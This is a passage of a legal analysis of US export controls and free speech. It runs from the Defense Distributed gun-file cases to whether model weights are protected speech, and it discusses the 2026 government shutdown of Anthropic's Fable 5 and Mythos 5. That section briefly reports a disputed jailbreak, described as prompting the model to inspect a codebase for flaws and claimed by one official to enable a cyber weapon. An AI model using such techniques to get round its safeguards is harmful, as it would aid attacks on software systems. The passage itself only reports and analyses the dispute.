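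The department reasoned, as it had in Daniel Bernstein's case, that anyone who posts a file where foreigners can reach it has exported it. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015. They argued that requiring approval before publication was a prior restraint, and that the rules were vague and lacked proper safeguards. The government replied that it was regulating what a 3D printer does with a file, not anyone's ideas. It feared that criminals and insurgents abroad would use the files to make undetectable, untraceable guns.

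The trial court refused to let the company post its files while the case continued. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit (2016), the appeals court for Texas and two other states, upheld the refusal by two votes to one. The majority compared the harms without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that waiting would temporarily cost the company some freedom, but files posted in the meantime would stay on foreign websites "essentially forever" (quoted in 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin*, 2016).

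This is Warren's disparity-of-risk argument, applied to pistols and rifle parts. It is less convincing here, partly because the danger is much smaller and partly because the pistol's files were already public (although the company also wanted to post others). The argument is also too broad, because nobody can take back a publication. A judge who treats that as decisive will make almost every publisher wait, including those likely to win.

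The dissenting judge thought the majority had let officials override the First Amendment by invoking national security. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (von Sohsten, 2026), the judge also objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will and that no court could properly review the refusal. Judge Fletcher had found the same faults in the encryption rules in 1999.

In November 2017, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017) urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, and the Court declined it in January 2018. But that July, the State Department settled and agreed to let the company publish its designs online. Huang calls this reversal inexplicable. Von Sohsten cites a State Department spokesman, who said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably lose on First Amendment grounds. The admission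 is striking, but it is a second-hand account of legal advice, and no court has to consider it.

Twenty-one state attorneys general sued to block the settlement, and a federal judge quickly stopped the release of the files. In 2020 the federal government moved export control of most civilian guns to the Commerce Department, but the files for making them stayed under the State Department because the states kept winning in the trial courts. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of change to the control lists, and the files moved to Commerce when that ruling took effect.

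### Section 734.7(c)

Huang describes the move as freeing the pistol's files for export, because the Commerce Department does not require approval before publication. This is true of most published information, which the EAR do not cover at all. But in January 2020 the department added an exception for some gun files, which it last amended in April 2024. It is paragraph (c) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, and under it a published file stays subject to the EAR if it meets three conditions:

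1. It contains software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, in one of four classifications on the control list.
2. Someone has made it available "by posting on the internet in an electronic format".
3. It is "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or other equipment that uses it to produce the firearm, frame or receiver.

Because of the second condition, the paragraph does not cover printed material. A gun design in a published book falls under the ordinary exclusion for published information, as most of the text of EFF's book did. The third condition leaves out written explanations of how guns work, even those posted online. If a file meets all three conditions, the usual licensing rules apply as if nobody had published it.

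The paragraph shows how a regulator can withdraw the exclusion for published material from one kind of file. The Commerce Department did this with one sentence specifying the product, the channel and the machine that uses the file. It did not need a new statute or a general restriction on publishing. The encryption exception in paragraph (b) is older but cruder, since it covers a whole class of software and then exempts the part whose source code meets certain conditions.

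A similar paragraph for AI would be easy to write. People post model weights online in electronic form, ready for a computer to load and run, so a drafter would mainly have to decide which models to name.

Such narrow drafting also helps the government in court. In Phil Karn's case, Judge Richey upheld the export control on the disk partly because Karn could still spread information about cryptography in other ways. Officials could make the same argument for paragraph (c), which doesn't restrict books, drawings or discussion. No court appears to have ruled on whether the paragraph is constitutional.

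### New Jersey's law

New Jersey acted without waiting for the federal rules. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing files for printable guns. The company took the files down and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead. That November the state made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in New Jersey who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers files "stored and displayed in electronic format as a digital model" that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. Like paragraph (c), it does not cover paper, but it does cover a file on a USB drive.

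Defense Distributed challenged both the threat and the law. The parties spent much of the next seven years arguing over whether a Texas or a New Jersey court should hear the case. The Fifth Circuit held that a Texas judge was wrong to send it to New Jersey, but the New Jersey court declined to send it back. In 2023 that court dismissed the complaint because the company had not explained what was expressive about the files. The judge invited the company to add the missing facts, but it appealed instead.

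It lost in February 2026. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, writing for all three judges of a Third Circuit panel, agreed with earlier appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that a court cannot assume that it does. The person relying on the First Amendment must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas, and "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside it altogether. A court decides by asking five questions:

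1. What kind of code is it technically, for example source code or object code?
2. How do people use it in practice?
3. Who is communicating through it, and is the recipient a person or a machine?
4. Is its purpose to perform a function, to express an idea, or both?
5. What does it communicate, if anything?

Krause rejected the comparison between source code and a musical score, which Judge Martin had relied on in Peter Junger's case. Playing music is always expressive, she wrote, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She instead compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical products even though they are full of information. She also read the Bernstein opinion more narrowly than its admirers do, as resting on evidence that cryptographers used source code to discuss their work.

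She did not apply her five questions to the gun files because the complaint lacked detail. It listed file formats, but not which files a printer could use, what they conveyed or how people used them. Some of the "files concerning" a gun might have been histories of it, in which case the law did not cover them. She acknowledged that design files may not fit neatly into either source code or object code, and left the question open.

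Commentators have read the ruling in opposite ways. The gun-control group Everytown, which had supported New Jersey in the case, titled its article *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. Everytown's title overstates the ruling, because a better complaint might have survived. Bloomberg Law's view is hard to reconcile with a ruling that requires publishers to prove something Junger did not have to prove.

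The company has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a court should consider what code does. Under Martin's opinion in the Sixth Circuit, a court considers function only when it weighs the government's reasons for a restriction. The Third Circuit considers function first, and if the code fails at that stage, the government never has to justify the restriction under the First Amendment. The lawyers add that their clients' files do not run by themselves, and that making a gun from one takes further software, equipment and human judgment. They also report that a federal trial court in Florida adopted Krause's questions within two weeks.

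The disagreement is real and important, but this is an awkward case for settling it because the record contains so little information about the files. New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court then asked for a response, which New Jersey filed on 25 November 2026. The Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case. For now, Krause's ruling binds federal trial courts in New Jersey and the rest of the Third Circuit.

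EFF could have answered her questions fairly easily for *Cracking DES*. The book printed source code for engineers to read, alongside specifications and an explanation of what the machine proved about a government standard. A file on a server with no accompanying explanation, and no evidence of who reads it or why, would be much harder to defend.

### How the weapon cases differ from the DES cracker

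| | DES cracker | *The Progressive* | Defense Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in danger? | People and companies using DES, who could switch ciphers | Potentially whole populations | Anyone who might face an untraceable gun |
| Did the publication make the object directly? | No; a builder needed custom chips and about $210,000 | No; a builder needed a large industry | Almost, if the file was machine-ready and the user had a suitable printer |
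| Were copies already abroad? | Not of EFF's design, but Wiener's had been in print since 1993 | The judge thought not; newspapers printed the information within months | Almost certainly, after 100,000 downloads |
| Did the rule reach paper? | No | Yes | Munitions rules: probably; New Jersey's law and paragraph (c): no |

The entry for the munitions rules is "probably" because they define technical data as information required to design or make a weapon, and that definition isn't limited to electronic files. The State Department never had to say whether it would have stopped a book of gun drawings.

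The courts' decisions can't be explained by how directly a publication lets a reader make the object. The hydrogen bomb article was the furthest from a finished weapon, yet it drew the most drastic order, because Warren cared about how many people might die and how soon. Directness matters much more to legislators and regulators. Paragraph (c) and New Jersey's law both depend on whether a machine can use the file, so neither covers paper. The Commerce Department had defended its control of Karn's disk in the same way. The argument is stronger for guns, because someone with a gun file and a printer has little left to do, whereas EFF's readers still had to pay for a machine.

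The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* once the hydrogen bomb secret had been published elsewhere, but the State Department pursued Defense Distributed for five years even though copies of its gun files were available elsewhere. One difference is that the hydrogen bomb article contained a single secret, so the government had nothing left to protect once it was out. Gun designers keep producing new files, so officials could hope to stop the next one even after failing to contain the first. The DES cracker was more like the article, since one set of scans in Europe gave everyone the whole design.

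The biggest difference is that publishing a weapon design does little to help the people the weapon endangers. A bank that read about EFF's machine learned that its cipher was weak and could replace it. Morland and his editor claimed a similar benefit, arguing that the article would show Americans how little secrecy protected them. Warren answered that people could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. It is hard to see what someone living near a likely target could have done with those details. A gun file likewise helps people who want a gun but does almost nothing for anyone who might be shot with one.

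## Do US export rules today restrict publishing model weights?

As of early December 2026, no publicly known US export rule requires a licence to post a model's weights online for anyone to download. The EAR exclude published technology and software, and posting something on a public website counts as publishing it. This exclusion does not cover weights that a developer keeps private. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two AI models that Anthropic, an American company, ran on its own servers, and it could try to do the same with weights that a company is about to release.

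### The publication exclusion

Section 734.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations takes unclassified technology and software outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It gives five examples of how this can happen:

1. Anyone who wants the material can subscribe to it or buy it.
2. A library or other collection open to the public holds it.
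3. Someone hands it out without limit at a conference or trade show that interested members of the public can attend.
4. Someone distributes it without limit in any other form, including by posting it on a public website.
5. Someone submits it to co-authors, journal editors, conference organisers or certain researchers, intending it to become public if accepted.

The exclusion has two exceptions, one for encryption software and one for files that a machine can use directly to make guns, and model weights fall under neither. The exclusion covers both technology and software, so it applies whichever of the two weights are. Lawyers could argue about that classification, since nobody writes weights and they are not instructions in the usual sense.

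The condition about further dissemination matters more for AI because companies often attach terms to the weights they post. A developer that gives its weights only to approved applicants and forbids them to pass the files on has not published the weights in this sense. Terms that only forbid certain uses are less of a problem because they do not stop anyone from sharing the files.

The exclusion applies equally to model weights published on paper and online, so printing them, as EFF printed its code, would give a publisher no legal advantage over uploading them. Printing could matter again if the Commerce Department wrote an exception only for weights posted online, like the one for gun files.

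This is the text as of 13 August 2026. In November 2026, a Commerce Department rule amended the same part of the regulations, but its summary mentions no change to the exclusion.

### ECCN 4E091 and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department has put model weights on its control list once, through the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule dealt mainly with exports of AI chips, but it also added an entry, ECCN 4E091, which the Bureau of Industry and Security described as a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Closed-weight models are those whose developers do not release the weights.

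The entry applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, would take nearly four months to do that many. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, officials were to review licence applications with a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse unless the applicant gave them a good reason not to.

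Published weights were exempt, however much computation had gone into training them. The Bureau said it exempted them because, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting people publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks. That judgment was based on the open models of early 2025, and officials could have revised it as open models improved.

There was also a legal reason to leave open weights uncontrolled, whether or not it influenced the Bureau. The "E" in 4E091 marks the entry as technology, and section 734.7 already excluded published technology from the EAR, with two exceptions. To control open weights, the Bureau would have had to add a third, but it didn't change how the section treats published weights.

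*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open-source AI development outside the export controls. The result does look odd, because a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for the whole world. This was tolerable while companies had strong commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, because the rule then covered most of the weights that officials worried about, but it gets harder to defend as open models catch up.

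Nobody ever had to comply with ECCN 4E091. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to prepare for the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that in May Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told officials not to enforce it. The new administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation".

The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The bureau did so in a new rule mostly about foreign companies' access to advanced chips, and noted that nobody had ever enforced the old one.

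Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR, even though they are no longer on the control list. Part 744 of the regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence because of who will receive an item or how they will use it. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. It had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one about an AI model in June 2026.

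### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

After receiving the letter on 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either of its two most capable models to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The models were Fable 5, which was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that day. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access in the middle of its evaluation.

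The government gave no detailed reasons in the letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It said officials had described the evidence only verbally. According to the company, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

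David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a much more alarming account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

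Both accounts come from interested parties, and the public record does not show which is more accurate. Rozenshtein also writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If so, the danger alone does not easily explain the letter.

The department eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations or to its own foreign staff. Anthropic still needed permission to provide it to anyone else, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

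On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of scoring how serious a jailbreak is.

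In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the 18-day shutdown on the lack of a standard process for judging the security risks of such models. That seems right, because the department imposed and relaxed the restriction by private letter, and the public still does not know what test Fable 5 failed or how it later passed.

In a ChinaTalk discussion of the letter, Chris McGuire pointed out that the administration was declining to enforce the Biden-era controls on models while introducing its own. The new controls went further in one respect, because the June letter stopped people from using models whose weights never left Anthropic's control, while the Biden-era ECCN 4E091 covered the transfer of weights.

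### Is using a hosted model an export?

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users send it prompts over the internet and get back answers. It is far from obvious that this counts as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the legal basis of the June letter was "novel and uncertain".

The department cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which covers military-intelligence uses and users connected with certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the restriction applied to foreign nationals of all countries, including Britain and Canada, and the department did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models served. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This provision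 fits AI better, but a licence requirement for exports still applies only if there is an export.

The deemed export rules do not cover using Fable 5, because they require a "release" of the technology. The Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

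The Commerce Department's best reply is to point to distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability this way, giving that rival access starts to look like slowly transferring the model itself. Anthropic has made this argument easier for the government by warning repeatedly that Chinese companies were distilling its models.

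But the EAR's treatment of object code counts against the argument. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. If the chance of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it would at most justify restrictions on suspicious customers, not on every foreigner.

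Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that the model's answers are the exports. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. An answer that told a foreign user how to build a controlled cyber weapon might qualify, and the user would clearly have received it. Just Security makes the related point that controls on weights leave outputs largely unaddressed. The theory might support a control on dangerous answers, but it supports the June letter much less well, because the department restricted the models as a whole, including for harmless tasks such as spreadsheet work.

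A recent House vote also suggests that existing law does not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that already exists, but Rozenshtein thinks the House acted because the controls had not traditionally applied to online software services.

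Commerce probably exceeded its authority when it restricted ordinary use of the models, but that argument doesn't help anyone who wants to publish weights. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release. A publisher needs the exclusion in section 734.7 instead.

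The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that exclusion as a "plausible out" for Anthropic, because it covers widely disseminated software. This is unconvincing because, although hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, nobody could download it or pass it on, so Anthropic had not disseminated it. The essay's own best argument is that users never receive the model.

### Legion Legaltech v. United States

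The only known court challenge to the June letter came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued the government on 23 June in the federal trial court in Washington, DC. Legion is American and depended on Anthropic's models, but some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because, it argued, a company that falls behind in AI cannot make up the lost time.

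Legion asked the court to set the restriction aside and said it would seek an order suspending it in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises Legion's main claim, that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute on which the president's sanctions rest. The emergency-powers statute bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and Legion argued that this protection applied to the case.

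The informational-materials argument is the most interesting one for publishers, since openly released weights look more like informational material than a hosted service does. But it would help them mainly if the government tried to restrict weights through economic sanctions, because the export-control statute contains no limit protecting informational material.

No ruling or dismissal appears to have been reported. The case may never produce a ruling on what counts as an export, because Legion sued and a week later got back what it had lost, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion can respond that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restriction, and courts sometimes hear a case after the defendant has backed down if the defendant could easily start again. Daniel Bernstein's case, however, ended without a final ruling after the government backed down.

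### Could a letter stop a release before publication?

Suppose a company announces it will post the weights of a powerful model next week, and the Commerce Department sends it an "is informed" letter today. The exclusion applies to technology that someone has already made available to the public, so the EAR cover the weights until their release. The department can therefore require a licence to export them, and the dispute would be over whether publishing them is an export that needs one.

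The better reading of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) is that posting model weights online doesn't require a licence. Section 734.7 lists posting online among the ways to take technology outside the EAR, and it doesn't require anyone to ask permission first. If posting needed a licence, the exclusion would do nothing for the original publisher. The regulations also have a special rule that counts posting encryption software online as an export, and the lack of such a rule for other technology supports this reading. A letter from the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on items that the EAR cover, but it probably can't change which items they cover.

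The government would reply that the weights are still covered when the letter arrives, and that an upload that sends copies abroad is an export in the ordinary sense, a transmission out of the United States. It could also rely on the statute's provision for interim controls on emerging technology. This argument is weaker, but a judge might stop the release without accepting it. The Fifth Circuit kept Defense Distributed's gun files offline during the lawsuit largely because nobody could recall them later, and nobody could recall published weights either.

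| Where the weights are | Do the EAR cover them? | What a letter could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers, unreleased | Yes | Require a licence to send them abroad or give them to foreign staff |
| About to go online for everyone | Yes, until publication | Delay the release, though the company would have a good legal argument |
| Online, for approved users who may not share them | Probably | Require a licence for foreign users |
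| Online for everyone, without limits on sharing | No | Nothing, unless Commerce first changes section 734.7 |

A company might obey a letter even if the letter would not hold up in court. Anthropic disagreed with the June letter but obeyed it within hours. Large AI companies have to consider their government contracts and investors, and they would risk serious penalties if they published before the dispute was settled. A professor or a small volunteer group might be more willing to fight, but they are unlikely to have trained the kind of model that would prompt such a letter.

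If weights are speech, such a letter would also be a prior restraint, with few of the safeguards that courts require. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the government should build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them anyway. The June letter would be a poor model for such a system, because Anthropic had no published standard to meet and could not tell how long the restriction would last.

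### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of their weights when they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks afterwards, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that everyone has to pass through and that a government can police.

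Just Security notes that someone who has the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for harmful purposes, or study it to build a competing one. A licence requirement imposed after publication would bind law-abiding Americans but would not affect copies already abroad, as happened with encryption source code in the 1990s.

The second half depends on finding suitable chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious candidate, because weights are useless without hardware to run them on and chips can't be downloaded. The November 2026 rule takes this approach by restricting chips for overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from certain countries. Its weakness is that running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Controls on chips can limit how many copies of an open model a foreign government runs, but they probably can't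 stop it from running a few.

Another possible chokepoint is the company that hosts an open model, since many customers lack the hardware to run a large one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers focus more on firms that provide access to models and abandon export controls that impose serious costs without achieving their aims. A host can cut off an abusive customer, which the developer of an open model cannot do, but this does not stop a user who runs the model privately.

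### Proposals on open weights

Most proposals in the second half of 2026 concerned imports of Chinese open-weight models, not exports of American ones. In July, reports that officials were considering banning American companies from using the Chinese models set off a public fight. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials had hinted at export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models.

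Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

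Export controls would be an odd way to keep Chinese models out of the United States. One threat was to put their developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Listing would make it harder for a Chinese company to buy American chips, but would not in itself stop Americans from downloading weights it had already published. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had taken no such action as of October. The American response had instead combined bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation, and support for American competitors.

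A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already used Chinese models widely, mainly because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. It also found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at that price and performance.

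That report's first recommendation is to "build the American alternative". A licence requirement for publishing American weights would make that harder, so worry about Chinese models is currently one of the best political protections American open-weight developers have. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance also pressed Congress on 2 December to keep open-weight models available, partly because they lower costs.

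The proposals most likely to affect publication are not specifically about open weights. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that Senate negotiators were working on in September. It would let the government block unsafe models, require AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, and override state AI laws. If a final version let officials block a model before release, they could stop the publication of its weights without having to treat publication as an export.

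The administration also has a framework for reviewing AI models, but it had not published it by mid-October, so developers could not check whether it applied to open weights. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) treats the framework as effectively a licensing system and writes that it is unclear which models it covers.

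## Would a court treat model weights as protected speech?

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights. If the government blocked a release, the developer would almost certainly argue that the weights are protected, and legal scholars disagree about whether that argument would succeed. A judge would probably give the weights of a large commercial model weak protection or none. If a court treated them as speech, a licensing law with clear standards and quick judicial review could well survive, but a private letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 probably would not.

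The closest cases concern model outputs, training-data disclosure and government retaliation rather than weights. In 2025, the first court to consider whether a language model's output is speech was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and the case then settled (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold 2026) calls California an early test case for such laws. Anthropic won a First Amendment ruling against the Department of Defense in August 2026 because the department had punished the company for its own speech (Guariglia 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*), a claim that did not depend on whether a model is speech.

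### The case against protection

In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla relied on the source code cases to warn the Commerce Department that export controls on published weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein replied that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights serve as instructions to a machine. He printed the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can learn nothing from the weights without running the model or analysing it with a computer.

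His argument leaves much of AI research protected, including papers and the readable programs used to train models. An engineer who publishes a training program is in much the same position as Daniel Bernstein was with Snuffle. The distinction also helps the government, because officials who restrict only weights can point out that the developer is still free to explain how it built the model.

Rozenshtein added a second argument with fellow law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They point out that no human writes weights. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as expressive when someone intends "to convey a particularized message" and the audience is likely to understand it. The professors think weights meet neither condition.

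That test is less strict than it sounds. In 1995 the Supreme Court said that expression does not need a narrow, clear message to be protected, because such a requirement would exclude Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky." But Pollock meant his paintings to be looked at, and hardly anyone releases weights for that purpose. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) concludes for similar reasons that releasing weights is conduct, not speech.

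Rozenshtein also considers the objection that weights are scientific data. The raw output of a seismograph is just as hard to read, yet a ban on publishing it would look like censorship. He answers that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. That answer fits a chatbot, but it is weaker for a small model that scientists publish mainly so that others can study it.

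### The case for protection

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He thinks a model's weights deserve more protection than the programs that run them. He treats the algorithms as instructions, which courts usually let the government regulate under intermediate scrutiny, and the weights as data that encode an enormous body of human writing that the developer chose and arranged.

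He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a Supreme Court majority reasoned that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even if it uses algorithms to do so. He sees no reason to treat the selection of training texts differently, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained only on MSNBC's. People can't read model weights, but he points out that they can't read the etched surface of a CD either, and nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects the music on it.

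The CD comparison has a weakness. A court that protects a CD is protecting the recording it plays back, which somebody made, whereas a model produces new text that nobody wrote. Paradis acknowledges that models transform their sources far more than a CD does, but sees nothing in existing law that makes this difference important.

*NetChoice* is also an imperfect precedent for protecting model weights, because a social media company shows its users the posts it selected, while a chatbot does not normally show them its training documents. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that she was unsure whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove. A court could also rule that the government may not dictate a developer's choice of training texts, yet leave the resulting weights unprotected.

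Paradis's theory depends on models being made of human expression, but developers now also train them on machine-written text and on tasks that a computer grades. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) proposes that courts look at evidence such as how much of the training data people created and how many generations separate the rest from a human source. Mwafulirwa thinks current models still have an unbroken link to human expression. He is writing about chatbots' answers, but the same evidence would matter for weights.

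A developer could instead argue that the model expresses the developer's values. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, notes that Anthropic's employees write a "constitution" of values and the company trains its Claude models to follow it. Özden compares this with a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's custom wedding websites as pure speech. The argument would help against an order to train different values into a model, but much less against a licensing rule about dangerous abilities, especially since anyone who downloads the weights can train the developer's values out.

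### Does interpretability research make weights readable?

In Lawfare in 2024, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein stressed that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin to understand a medium-sized model. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, have become much better at this since then, so an argument that nobody can understand weights is a poor one to rely on for long.

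Judge Fletcher protected Bernstein's source code because cryptographers wrote it partly for one another to read, not because an expert could eventually work out what it did. Interpretability researchers usually learn about a model by experiment. They run it, record which parts become active on which inputs, and explain the results in a paper. The paper is clearly speech, but the model does not become speech because scientists learn something from it. Security researchers also take object code apart to learn how it works, and courts have not treated it as speech on that ground.

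The Second Circuit's test in the DVD case is more favorable to publishers because it protects instructions that communicate information a person can understand. If a researcher could explain what a group of weights does, that group might qualify. A judge would then have to decide, without precedent, how much of a model people must understand before the whole file qualifies.

Researchers also modify downloaded models by training them further, merging them, or removing a behaviour, and then post the new weights for others to examine. This is the best factual evidence that people use weights to communicate ideas, since programmers shared source code in much the same way. Usually, though, the idea is in the accompanying paper, and colleagues download the weights to run them. One exception is a tiny network whose weights a researcher sets by hand to demonstrate an algorithm. In that case, the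 weights themselves arguably express the idea.

### Do users have a right to receive a model?

Most scholars have focused on what models produce. In *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), Salib argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot answers a question. Its developers built it to be able to say almost anything, including things they have never thought of or would reject. Its users are asking for something they don't already know. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

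Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. According to Lawfare, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy emphasise that no human knows what a model will say as it says it, while David Atkinson and two colleagues argue that models have no intent to communicate. Lyons disagrees and thinks the First Amendment protects many chatbot outputs.

Even if Salib is right, the First Amendment also protects listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Evelyn Aswad notes in the *Journal of Free Speech Law* (2026) that some scholars think AI outputs are protected at least through users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) combines a right to information with the editorial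 argument that Paradis uses.

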